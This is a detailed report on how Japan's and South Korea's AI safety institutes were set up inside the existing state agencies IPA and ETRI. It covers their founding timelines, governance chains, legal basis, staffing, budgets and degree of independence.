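# Japan's and Korea's AI safety institutes inside existing state IT agencies

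## The two institutes and the agencies that house them

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests artificial intelligence systems and studies their risks, usually without power to license or ban them. Japan founded one in February 2024, and South Korea followed that November. Both governments used existing agencies rather than creating free-standing organisations. Japan placed its institute's secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency for IT security, skills and digital standards. South Korea opened its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory that has long worked on mobile telephony.

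Such an institute researches how AI systems can do harm and how to measure that harm. It also evaluates models by running them through a series of tasks. Testers may ask a model for help in breaking into a computer network, for instance, and score how far the answers would get an attacker. They may also try to talk the model out of its safeguards, which is known as red teaming. Institutes turn what they learn into written guidance for companies and public offices, and they compare methods with their counterparts abroad. J-AISI (2026), a set of slides introducing the Japanese institute, lists ten members of the network that links them: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

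An AI safety institute generally cannot order a company to do something or punish it for refusing, as a regulator can. It needs developers to let it test their models, companies to adopt its guidance, and ministries or parliaments to turn its findings into rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, imposes duties of transparency, safety and accountability on high-risk and generative AI and also provides for an AI safety institute, according to a page in the OECD's policy database headed *인공지능안전연구소*, the institute's Korean name.

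Japan's institute (J-AISI) is a joint undertaking of twelve ministries and agencies and five public technical bodies, with its secretariat in IPA. It describes its job as supporting public and private efforts to use AI safely, acting as the national hub for AI safety, and working with institutes abroad. The OECD's entry, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), puts more weight on testing and calls the institute a hub for the "technical assessment of advanced AI systems". J-AISI's own list of roles is more modest and mentions examining evaluation methods, which is different from examining models.

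South Korea's institute (Korea AISI) is a department of ETRI, a research laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. ETRI's *Organization* lists it in the same column as the laboratories for AI computing, telecommunications and the metaverse. The last part of the institute's Korean name means "research institute", which is probably why some English reports call it the AI Safety Research Institute. Japan's institute, by contrast, is shared by many ministries, and IPA houses its working office.

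### IPA before 2024

IPA began in October 1970 as a corporation the Japanese state set up to build a domestic software industry. On 5 January 2004 it became an incorporated administrative agency, a legal form Japan uses for bodies that carry out public tasks outside the ministries. Such an agency is a legal person with its own president, accounts and staff, but a minister sets its goals for several years at a time, and the agency writes a plan to meet them. The minister grades the results every year. IPA's current goals run from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2027 (Japanese fiscal years begin in April). Its employees are not national civil servants, according to a 2013 record from Kantei, the prime minister's office.

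IPA's founding statute is a 1970 law on the promotion of information processing. According to the summary in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *独立行政法人 情報処理推進機構（非特定）*, the law's aims include developing and using software, making information processing secure and reliable, supporting firms in the industry, and improving knowledge and skills. The law gave IPA a broad remit long before AI safety institutes existed.

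The agency was small for most of its life. In April 2013 it had 255 employees, 86 of them part-time, according to *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構（IPA）の概要* (2013), a profile by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). That year it had an operating grant of ¥3.67 billion, which the ministry pays for running costs and assigned tasks, and it collected ¥2.61 billion in examination fees. Ten years later it was considerably larger. An internal staff event in July 2023 drew 375 people, which gives a rough minimum for the headcount. IPA's annual report for the year to March 2024, *令和5事業年度 事業報告書*, shows receipts of about ¥22.5 billion and spending of ¥18.0 billion.

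Information security is IPA's best-established line of work. According to IPA's chronology, the government designated it in 1990 to receive reports of computer viruses. It opened a security centre in 1997 and began taking reports of software vulnerabilities in 2004. Later it added a scheme for companies to share information about attacks, a team that helps victims of targeted attacks, and a centre that trains staff from power plants, factories and other infrastructure. It also certifies the security of IT products and helps run CRYPTREC, a programme that checks whether the ciphers used in government systems are still secure.

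IPA reaches far more people through the national examinations it runs for IT engineers. The examination centre moved to IPA in 2004 from the foundation JIPDEC, according to JIPDEC's corporate history. The entry-level test, the IT Passport, drew about 253,000 applicants in fiscal 2022, the tenth yearly rise in a row by METI's count. IPA also maintains the Digital Skill Standards, which set out what office workers and specialists should know about digital technology.

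Its work on digital standards is newer. In 2020 IPA opened a design centre that writes common specifications so that systems built by different companies can exchange data. These have covered smart buildings, payments and the carbon footprint of car batteries, among other things. METI scored this work in its review of IPA for fiscal 2023, *中期目標管理法人 年度評価 評価の概要様式*. A specification earned half marks when it was published and full marks once at least two companies were receiving services that had passed a certification or similar check for conformity with it. The score rose further if the government made the specification a requirement or if it became an international standard. Separately from the scored work, IPA published a guide in July 2023 to setting requirements for sensitive computer systems, and users had downloaded it 22,916 times by the following March. The agency knew how to convene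 experts, publish a document and get people to use it, but little of this work required staff who train or probe large AI models.

IPA has since changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, keeping its Japanese legal name and abbreviation. IPA confirms the change and explains that its work now goes well beyond promoting information technology. The exact date, 5 June 2026, comes only from Washinmura's *Japan's IPA Unveils New Brand Identity with 'Beyond Digital' Tagline* (2026), a machine-made summary of the agency's announcement, but later documents are consistent with it. IPA (2026), for example, used the new name for a panel meeting on 14 July. Usage still varies. J-AISI's slides of 1 July use the new name in most places but "IT Promotion Agency, Japan" in one list, and the OECD's entry of 30 July uses the old name. All these names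 refer to the same agency, and the abbreviation IPA is correct for every period.

### ETRI before 2024

ETRI dates from 1976 and is a government-funded research institute, a non-profit body that the South Korean state pays to do research in a given field. It is much larger than IPA. At the end of 2023 it had about 2,700 employees, including some 1,900 researchers, and a research budget of $560 million, according to *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, its exhibitor profile for the telecoms trade fair MWC Barcelona. IPA's total spending was less than a quarter of that budget at the exchange rates of the time.

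ETRI became known for its work in telecommunications. In the 1980s it developed a digital telephone exchange and a memory chip. In the 1990s it commercialized CDMA, a method that lets many mobile phones share the same radio band, and it says it was the first in the world to do so. Mobile television, wireless broadband and the fourth-generation standard LTE-Advanced followed, according to Asia Research News' *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute(ETRI)*. CDMA and LTE-Advanced are technical standards that many manufacturers share, and this kind of research succeeds when others adopt the standard and license the patents on it.

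ETRI has therefore taken patents seriously. It held 14,154 registered patents in May 2024, including 7,293 foreign patents across 52 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Receives 'Presidential Citation' at Inventors' Day Ceremony*. In 2004 it became the first public institution in Korea to adopt a patent strategy, and in 2021 it adopted a separate one for AI. By its fortieth anniversary, ETRI counted 5,694 technologies transferred to outside users and about 829 billion won in royalties.

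ETRI's claims about the economic value of this work should be treated with some caution. On an anniversary page, ETRI lists 363 trillion won next to LTE-Advanced, but that figure is the sales revenue Korean equipment makers were expected to earn from 2015 to 2021, and most of it would owe little to any one laboratory. Elsewhere ETRI estimates the "economic ripple effect" of the same technology at about 13 trillion won, though it has an interest in that figure too.

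ETRI was already working on AI when Korea AISI arrived. The trade-fair profile lists AI first among ETRI's fields, and one of ETRI's earlier products was a portable interpreter between Korean and English, Japanese and Chinese. At its annual conference in November 2023, ETRI showed AI chips, quantum computing and 6G mobile technology, which The Korea Times' *Korea showcases AI chips, 6G tech to maintain competitiveness* (2023) described as a bid to drive industrial innovation. A safety institute at ETRI would have AI researchers nearby, but it would also work alongside people whose job is to make the technology succeed.

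### What a host supplies

A host agency gives a new body legal personality, which lets it sign contracts, employ people and hold money. Without it, a group of officials cannot rent a server or hire an engineer in its own name. J-AISI and Korea AISI had this capacity immediately because J-AISI's secretariat was placed in IPA and Korea AISI in ETRI. However, the host's president carries the final legal responsibility, so the head of the institute may need the consent of a president who also has other duties.

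IPA already had permanent employees, contract staff and people on loan from companies and ministries, so J-AISI did not need to create its own terms of employment. But IPA must compare its pay with that of civil servants and similar private firms and publish the result. Even before J-AISI existed, IPA's plan called for a review of its personnel system so that it could compete for good staff. A pay scale that suits examiners and security analysts may not attract people AI companies also want to hire.

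To protect public money, IPA has to buy through open competition unless an exception is unavoidable. An internal desk checks each purchase beforehand, and a committee reviews contracts that drew only one bidder. A new institute inside IPA gets a purchasing office that auditors already trust, but the rules also slow its purchases, which could hurt if it suddenly needs computing power to test a newly released model. METI and IPA knew about the delays, and in its plan for 2023 to 2027 IPA promised to list the problems in its purchasing and make decisions faster.

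An institute housed in an existing agency can share its offices, networks and administrative staff. An institute that handles confidential information about AI models needs secure networks. IPA was already monitoring its system logs, and in fiscal 2023 it introduced software that checks staff computers for signs of intrusion. ETRI's organisation chart shows planning, administration and external relations divisions alongside the laboratories and the safety institute, so Korea AISI did not have to build these from scratch. Sharing these systems also means following rules that people elsewhere in the organisation wrote for other purposes.

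A host agency's tie to its ministry brings money, information and political backing. It can also give the agency a reason to support the institute it houses. METI gave IPA an A for fiscal 2023, citing the early launch of J-AISI as one reason, although the launch was not among that year's numerical targets. The tie also lets the ministry give the agency more work. In July 2024, one user group told METI's reviewers that IPA was receiving a large number of tasks, and meant this as praise for how the agency coped.

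IPA has taken on more work since J-AISI's secretariat arrived, according to Matano (俣野, 2026), *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, a set of slides by the agency's executive officer for management planning. It is now jointly supervised by the Digital Agency and has a part in linking data across society, further cybersecurity duties, and a role in providing investment and loan guarantees for semiconductor and AI companies. Matano warns that an organisation growing this way splits into silos, with people, money and information scattered and priorities unclear. In response, IPA created a central planning office and a new tier of executive officers in July 2025, and set up a board review that decides which fields get staff and funds. J-AISI now competes with other parts of the agency in that review. The slides do not show whether it has lost anything as a result.

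Most of these rules and services are on record. Establishing their effect on two young institutes is harder and requires answering four questions. Were the terms each host could offer good enough to hire and keep people able to test advanced AI models? How far could each institute choose its own priorities and speak in its own name? Did the host's existing administration let it move faster, and did that advantage last once the urgent work was testing new models rather than opening an office? Did it end up doing the kind of work its host already did well?

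## How the institutes were founded, and why existing agencies were chosen

Japan's institute opened 55 days after the prime minister announced it, while South Korea's opened 190 days after the president's announcement. Both were placed inside existing agencies, so having a host agency cannot by itself explain how quickly an institute opens.

### Japan, May 2023 to February 2024

J-AISI traces its origins to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, according to its introductory slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (November 2024 edition). At the summit, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on international rules for generative AI. In October, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit in November, where it and the United States announced safety institutes.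 On 1 December, the G7's digital ministers agreed on a policy framework that brought the Hiroshima work together.

Kishida announced a Japanese institute on 21 December 2023 at the AI Strategy Council, a panel of academics, lawyers and company heads that advises the government. The agenda for the 25-minute meeting did not mention an institute. He raised it in his closing remarks, according to the minutes (Cabinet Office, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). He pointed to the British and American bodies and said that Japan needed its own to research ways of evaluating AI safety and to draw up standards. He wanted it to open around January 2024 but did not say which organisation would house it.

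J-AISI opened inside IPA on 14 February, two weeks after Kishida's target month ended. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a joint release with the Cabinet Office and IPA, gave it three provisional duties: studying standards for safety evaluation, studying how to carry out evaluations, and working with institutes abroad.

J-AISI already had a name, a director and an office when the ministries and technical bodies behind it held their first joint meeting on 29 February, fifteen days after the launch. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science policy, told them that the institute could not produce good results without their cooperation and asked them to help with staff, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024).

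### South Korea, April to November 2024

In South Korea the idea first appeared in an industrial plan. On 9 April 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol chaired a meeting on semiconductors at which the government presented nine technology projects, including one on AI safety, meant to make the country one of the world's top three in AI. Yoon first spoke publicly of an institute on 21 May, in his opening remarks at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the British summit. An official in his office said the government wanted to open the institute within the year but was still discussing "where and how to set it up" and how to pay for it, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*.

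The next day, Lee Jong-ho, the minister of science and ICT, said at a press briefing after the summit's ministerial session that the institute would open at ETRI (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). Either the ministry had already chosen ETRI and the president's office had not said so, or the ministry made the choice very quickly.

Settling the details took another six months. Officials visited the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan to study their institutes. An advisory committee and then a preparatory committee drew up the Korean institute's aims, functions and operating plan. In June, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, was already discussing candidates for director, including Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI research at the cloud business of the internet company Naver.

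In September, the institute's role still needed to be defined, 유, 노 and colleagues (2024) wrote in *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점*, a comparison of foreign institutes published by the Software Policy & Research Institute, a Korean think tank. They expected the institute to develop safety tests, basic technology and standards, and to support these with policy research and cooperation with companies and other countries.

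On 18 October the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) presented the finished plan to a 25-member committee that included the prime minister. The institute would have policy, evaluation and technology divisions and occupy part of a research building in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The search for a director was still under way, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The ministry expected the institute to launch in time for a meeting of foreign institutes in the United States on 20 and 21 November. The opening ceremony took place on 27 November, so either the launch was slightly late or the ministry considered the institute to be operating before the ceremony.

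### The reasons for choosing IPA and ETRI

Kenji Hiramoto, J-AISI's deputy director and secretary-general, gave the clearest explanation for the choice of IPA. At a seminar in July 2024, he said one reason was that IPA already had a Security Center whose research covered AI. Some people held posts in both the center and J-AISI, according to JIPDEC's record of the event. He did not give the other reasons.

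His explanation is credible but incomplete. The government formed the secretariat's five teams inside IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, not its Security Center, according to *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for the February meeting. Only one of the five was a security team, and its listed task was to study technology for countering disinformation. A year later, slides from AISI Japan (2025) still placed the secretariat in the Digital Infrastructure Center, alongside groups for data and software engineering, and showed the Information Security Center separately.

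IPA could also supply a manager who already knew several of the ministries involved. Hiramoto had headed its Digital Infrastructure Center since July 2023, after advising METI and the Cabinet Secretariat on information technology and leading data strategy at the Digital Agency, according to the June 2024 edition of AISI Japan's slides. METI, which oversaw IPA, was also writing AI guidelines for businesses with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Hiramoto's experience and METI's role may both have favoured IPA, but no official has been quoted giving either as a reason.

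Japan had other plausible hosts. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics and the research institute RIKEN, all public technical bodies, also joined the work. AIST was already active in international work on AI standards, and a participant at the July seminar asked how AIST's role differed from J-AISI's. Hiramoto replied that the two were meeting often to work this out. AIST or RIKEN would have been closer to Korea's choice of a research laboratory. But neither the December minutes nor the February plan compares possible hosts or discusses a free-standing institute.

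The February plan describes the British and American institutes as background, with no argument for or against copying either one. The United Kingdom had turned a temporary taskforce on advanced AI, which worked directly under its prime minister, into a permanent body inside government. The United States had set a precedent for using an existing agency by placing its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was also building a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups around the institute.

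The press reports of Lee's announcement give no reason for choosing ETRI. The official in Yoon's office had said the institute would be a "national research institution", which would favour a state laboratory such as ETRI over a regulator or a ministry office. ETRI also had AI researchers and belonged to the ministry in charge of the project. It is reasonable to guess that these factors influenced the choice, but no firmer evidence is available.

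ETRI's ability to pay well is less likely to be why it was chosen. On 26 June, five weeks after Lee had named ETRI, the government let state research institutes spend their technology royalties on staff. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. Bang said on 27 June that the change opened the way to hiring a leading scholar as director, according to Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Lee may have known the change was coming, but he does not mention it in his reported remarks.

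The main alternative discussed in Korea was for the state to do less of the work itself. SK, Samsung and Naver had started centres for reliable AI, and universities had similar projects. The official in Yoon's office described a national institute with these centres around it and said the government was considering how companies and academics could lead the work. The final plan kept part of this idea, and 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a cooperation agreement with the institute on opening day.

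### Whether an existing host made founding faster

Placing the institutes inside IPA and ETRI let both governments open them without first passing a law. J-AISI could work under IPA's 1970 statute. A new Japanese agency of the same legal type would have needed its own statute, which the government could hardly have drafted and passed in eight weeks. Korea AISI opened about a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act and more than a year before the Act took effect. Either institute would probably have opened later if its government had insisted on a separate legal body from the start.

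The hosts' existing staff and administration also saved time. The first Korean staff were to be ETRI employees and people on loan from other institutions. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* still directs job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. In Japan, J-AISI's five teams were based administratively in IPA's existing centre.

Using an existing agency saved less on office space in Korea. ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon, but the government chose a site in Pangyo for the institute, so it had to arrange offices that a department at headquarters might not have needed. The Japanese plan mentions no new site.

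Each institute still needed a director, a list of duties and agreement among the organisations expected to help, none of which its host agency could provide. Japan left much of this work until after the opening, which probably explains much of the gap between its 55 days and South Korea's 190. It opened J-AISI with provisional duties and did not sign a partnership agreement with its five technical bodies until August 2024, more than seven months after Kishida's announcement. South Korea finished its study visits, committees and operating plan before the opening, and had its wider cooperation agreement ready on the day.

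The choice of director also affected the timing. Japan appointed Akiko Murakami, a former AI researcher at IBM Japan, who kept her job at the insurer Sompo Japan. ETRI had begun its search by late June and was still looking in mid-October. It eventually appointed Kim Myung-joo. A part-time appointment is easier to arrange quickly because the director does not have to leave another employer, but it leaves the director less time for the institute. The Korean search was long enough that it may have determined the opening date as much as the planning did.

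Political deadlines had a similar effect. Kishida gave his officials about a month to open Japan's institute, while Yoon's office promised only that Korea's would open within the year. Korean officials had seven months, so they had less reason to open an unfinished organisation.

In a sponsored interview with Mynavi News in February 2026, Hiramoto said that J-AISI took about a month and a half to establish, slightly less than the dates show. He attributed this speed to the government's earlier work on AI safety, particularly the business guidelines, and did not mention IPA's administration. He managed both the institute and its home within IPA, so he was well placed to notice if IPA had made the difference. Both probably mattered, because the guidelines gave J-AISI something to work on immediately but could not have given it employees or the power to sign contracts.

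Testing whether a host agency speeds up an institute's opening would require a comparison with an institute that a government built from nothing. Britain's and America's don't qualify, because the British institute grew out of a taskforce and the American one joined NIST. Japan's case shows that a government with a suitable host can open an institute in under two months if it accepts temporary duties and a part-time director. South Korea had a host almost from the beginning and still took more than six months, so a host does not guarantee a quick opening.

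### What the institutes could do when they opened

On its first day, J-AISI had a website, a director and provisional duties. It could hold meetings, commission research and publish documents, but it had no established way to test an AI model. The February plan included a study of the test facilities the institute would need and set an August target for a draft red-teaming procedure.

J-AISI's first output was a "crosswalk" between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A crosswalk is a table showing which parts of two documents correspond. The two ministries published the Japanese guidelines in April 2024, combining and updating several older sets of voluntary guidance. The NIST framework organises the work of controlling AI risks under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The first part of the crosswalk, published on 30 April, compared terms,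 and a second part in September compared concepts.

Because NIST's framework already had crosswalks to other countries' guidelines and to international standards, the new crosswalk let companies use the framework as a common reference when comparing Japanese guidance with the rest. The work had begun in January 2024, before J-AISI existed, according to AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025). The institute took over a project in progress and finished the first part a month ahead of its own schedule. This shows that it could coordinate and publish quickly, but it is poor evidence of how long a new institute takes to become capable of testing models.

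Work that depended more on others took longer. J-AISI planned to publish a Japanese translation of NIST's framework by the end of March but released it in July, after checking the text with the US government. Its first guides for companies followed in September. At the July seminar, Hiramoto said the risk of general-purpose AI running out of control was not yet within J-AISI's scope. The staff knew of such risks from published research but had taken no concrete action on them because they were focusing on basic risk management first.

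The quick launch also left questions about J-AISI's structure unresolved. In January 2025, METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025), a plan for a research project, still described the institute's duties as provisional, in nearly the same words as the February 2024 plan. In its annual report, J-AISI called itself a "virtual organisation" and said it was hard to react quickly because its members worked under different information policies and several layers of management. A panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party later asked the government to let J-AISI hire experts independently and to make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for its work, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. A government designing a separate institute would have had to settle its hiring powers and oversight before opening it.

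Korea AISI opened with a fuller plan, but its published programme was also mostly work still to be done. It intended to work with its consortium to develop and test safety frameworks, study international rules and cooperate on safety technology, according to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The longer preparation had given it a director, three planned divisions and a list of partners, but it still had to hire most of its researchers, as the October plan had scheduled most recruitment for 2025.

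## Who directs the institutes, and how independent they are

Both institutes opened without a statute of their own, so their authority comes from the ministries above them and the agencies that house them. In Japan, a council led by the Cabinet Office sets J-AISI's policy, while IPA, which answers to METI and the Digital Agency, provides its legal personality and administration. In South Korea, authority runs in a single line from MSIT through a research council and ETRI's president to the institute's director. Neither institute controls its own budget or hiring, though both have more say over their projects.

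### Japan's chain of command

Under the AI law of 2025, Japan's prime minister heads an AI Strategy Headquarters made up of all the cabinet ministers, according to an outline of the law from the Cabinet Office. Below it is the Council of AISI, where the Cabinet Office and the other participants review government policy on AI safety. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a steering committee that turns this policy into projects and reports plans and results to the council. The secretariat inside IPA does the daily work, according to J-AISI's slides of July 2026.

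IPA is also one of the five technical bodies that take part alongside the twelve ministries and agencies. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists thirteen government names because two of them, the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office, belong to the Cabinet Secretariat. The government participants include the police, the defence ministry and the ministries for health, farming and transport.

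The Cabinet Office leads on policy but has no formal authority over IPA, which hires the staff and signs the contracts. METI and the Digital Agency have that authority, but they are only two of the council's many members.

The decision to expand J-AISI in 2025 and 2026 came from senior politicians. On 19 December 2025 a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for a much stronger institute. The same day, at the AI Strategy Headquarters, Sanae Takaichi, who had asked the ministries for staff in February 2024 and was now prime minister, told the ministers for AI strategy and for the economy to gather people from every ministry, universities and companies, and to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. Four days later the cabinet adopted an AI Basic Plan that promised to roughly double J-AISI's staff immediately.

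J-AISI's secretariat presented its own expansion plan on 22 January 2026 in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026). It proposed growing first to 60 people and then to about 100, a size it considered comparable with Britain's institute. It also noted that only three ministries had lent it staff so far. The other ministries on its council were evidently not obliged to do so.

From mid-February the Cabinet Office asked ministries to send people. In March it held two working-group meetings, interviewed the four research bodies that work with J-AISI, and met J-AISI's member ministries twice. On 7 April, three and a half months after the prime minister's order, it presented a draft plan, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), to a group of officials. The plan's roadmap provided for 60 people within a year and 100 within three, only half the prime minister's target.

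The Cabinet Office did not list IPA among the bodies interviewed in March. Under the plan, IPA provides staff who also hold other posts and helps build a place to test models. This suggests that IPA, as the host, has little influence over J-AISI's policy direction, although its rules still govern how J-AISI hires people and buys equipment.

The institute has more influence than its position suggests. In January the secretariat proposed combining three foreign approaches: in-house testing as in Britain and the United States, market rules as in the European Union, and open tools and research communities as in Singapore, Canada and South Korea. The Cabinet Office used almost the same slide in April. The party panel had said that every ministry needed to train specialists in AI safety and security, so the ministries may have had few people who could write an alternative.

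The January slides also proposed how to divide responsibilities between the ministries and J-AISI. Ministries would set policy for the industries they oversee. They would write safety benchmarks with J-AISI, with the ministries handling policy questions and J-AISI handling technical ones. J-AISI would advise on any certification scheme and lead investigations of AI systems that malfunction or that people misuse. For example, if J-AISI developed a good test for AI used in hospitals, it could publish the test, but the health ministry would decide whether hospitals had to use it.

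Some participants in the March consultations were dissatisfied with the structure. One comment was that Japan had no forum for discussing its position on international coordination. Another, made two years after the council first met, was a request for a regular place where the partner bodies could speak frankly. In its plan, the Cabinet Office said it would set up such a forum for the partners.

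### The legal basis in Japan

The AI law of 2025 left IPA's 1970 statute as J-AISI's legal basis. The Cabinet Office's outline of the law covers the AI Strategy Headquarters, a Basic Plan, research, training, international norms and the duties of companies, but does not name J-AISI.

The institute depends on the law indirectly. Article 18 provides for the AI Basic Plan, and J-AISI says the December 2025 plan calls for the institute's "fundamental strengthening". J-AISI also expects to provide technical support for Article 16 investigations into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. An earlier policy document, the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, designated J-AISI as Japan's central institution for AI safety.

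A cabinet can revise such plans without going to parliament. This made it easy to expand J-AISI's mission in December 2025, but a later cabinet could reduce it just as easily.

### South Korea's chain of command

In South Korea, MSIT is responsible for both AI policy and state research, which Japan divides among several ministries. The National Research Council of Science and Technology, a public body that oversees the country's government-funded science institutes, ranks between MSIT and ETRI. Korea AISI's director, Kim Myung-joo, works under ETRI's president.

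Korea's public records contain much less than Japan's about how decisions pass down this chain, but the institute's founding gives some idea. The science minister named ETRI as the host, MSIT presented the operating plan, and ETRI looked for a director. The research council does not appear in accounts of these steps, so it may matter more for routine supervision of ETRI than for the safety institute's policy.

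A decision to hire another model tester would probably begin with Kim. ETRI would recruit and employ that person. If the post needed new money, MSIT would have to request it in the budget and the National Assembly would have to approve it. Kim can argue for a post at each stage, but he cannot create one himself.

Funding can also determine what the institute studies. On opening day in November 2024, Kim told reporters that the institute would run safety evaluations on deepfakes because the country had already budgeted for measures against them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* (2024). Deepfakes were also a serious problem, and Kim had just discussed them with foreign institutes.

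Unlike J-AISI, Korea AISI is included in its country's AI law. According to the English version of a release by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), the AI Basic Act lists the institute with the National AI Committee as part of a "promotion system".

The Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gave the institute a statutory mandate but left it inside ETRI. It was still there eight months later, when a member of parliament was asking for an amendment to make it legally independent.

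### Division or affiliate

Sources differ on what kind of body Korea AISI is. On opening day, Asia Business Daily called it an affiliate of ETRI. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), a September ZDNet Korea report, uses the word *buseol* (부설), which means an attached institute. ETRI's organisation page lists it in the same column as ETRI's laboratories.

It is most accurate to call Korea AISI an internal division of ETRI with its own name, director and offices. ETRI's page is better evidence than news reports that call the institute an affiliate, because it is ETRI's own description of its structure. The institute's first staff were also to include ETRI employees, and its job advertisements send applicants to ETRI. Journalists may have called it an affiliate because it has a public director and a separate site in Pangyo, far from ETRI's headquarters.

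The distinction matters little in practice, because neither label implies that the institute is a legal person, and no source reports that it has its own budget or personnel powers.

### J-AISI's "unique situation"

J-AISI described its "unique situation" in its status report for 2025, and its staff described themselves as "thinking as we run". Much of this situation is common to every AI safety institute. Companies replace their products every month or quarter, foreign governments constantly publish new reports, and nobody has an established model for combining policy with technical work.

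In an arrangement particular to Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries decide the policy and pass it to J-AISI, which then studies safety evaluation, standards and ways of applying them. The Japanese edition of its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), uses the verb "instruct" (指示) for what the ministries do, which is blunter than the verb in the English edition. J-AISI wrote that Britain put its institute inside a ministry to unify decisions on policy and technology. In the United States, the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST work together. The European Commission has one team that both administers the AI law and promotes the use of AI.

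J-AISI also saw an advantage in being part of a government agency, writing that it can "directly promote policy" on AI safety. The reuse of its January slides suggests that ministries listen to it, but it cannot adopt a policy itself.

Later in the same report, J-AISI said it faces pressure to widen its work because users want help with using AI as well as making it safe. It also cited challenges with data quality and with problems that technology alone cannot solve. It said it struggles to recruit because AI specialists are scarce and public-sector conditions restrict what it can offer them.

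J-AISI repeated, almost unchanged, its complaint from a year earlier that it was a slow-moving "virtual organisation". For instance, some of its staff also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, so even sharing a confidential file could raise the question of which organisation's rules apply.

The Cabinet Office was more critical, writing in an appendix to its April plan that J-AISI had not become the command centre for Japan's research bodies and could only make use of their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics had built a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, which J-AISI then supplied to other countries under its own name. The research bodies have their own management and priorities, and a partnership agreement does not let J-AISI direct them.

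The Cabinet Office attributed J-AISI's lack of testing capacity, and its focus on guides for companies, to a shortage of people and money, and did not blame IPA. This is useful evidence about IPA's effect as host, but the Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger institute at the time and had little reason to look for other causes.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's and America's institutes are not independent of their governments either. The British one is inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so like Korea AISI it has a technical agency between it and the ministry.

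In Britain, the people who test models and the people who make policy work for the same minister, so a worrying test result does not have to pass through a host agency or a council of twelve ministries. In Japan, the result would go from the secretariat to ministries that may disagree about which of them should handle it. In South Korea, it would reach a single ministry, but the institute formally reports to that ministry through ETRI.

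A short chain of command also lets politicians change an institute's direction quickly. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it towards problems such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it on competitiveness and national security, including evaluating AI systems from adversary countries, according to the Cabinet Office.

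Japan's divided structure may offer some protection against sudden changes like these, since no single minister controls both policy and IPA. But J-AISI is moving in a similar direction, with plans for more work on cyberattacks and the misuse of advanced models, so the structure seems to have slowed the change more than prevented it.

### Four kinds of independence

An institute can be independent in some respects and dependent in others. It controls its budget if it receives its own money and decides how to spend it. It controls appointments if it chooses its leaders and staff and sets their terms. It controls its research agenda if it can decide what to study and test, including subjects the government would prefer to avoid. It controls publication if it can release findings without permission, even when they embarrass a ministry or a company the government supports.

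In the table, "low" means another body makes the main decisions, and "partial" means the institute decides within limits set by others. "High" would mean the institute decides alone, but neither institute has that grade. The grades are judgements based on public documents, and the evidence is weaker for South Korea.

| Independence over | J-AISI | Korea AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Low: depends on ministries and IPA | Low: a lawmaker is seeking a budget of its own |
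| Appointments | Low: a party panel is seeking power to hire | Low: recruits through ETRI |
| Research agenda | Partial: government sets policy, director's committee settles projects | Partial: government plans and budgets shape the work |
| Publication | Partial: publishes widely, mostly guidance | Unclear: unfavourable results have reached parliament |

Both institutes have money assigned to their work, but neither can raise or move it freely. J-AISI gets its funds through ministries and IPA, whose board decides which of the agency's fields get more. The party panel asked for regular grants from the Cabinet Office and METI, which implies that J-AISI could not count on them. Korea AISI had a 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won, according to Lee Jeong-heon, but Lee's demand for an independent budget suggests that the institute does not control that money.

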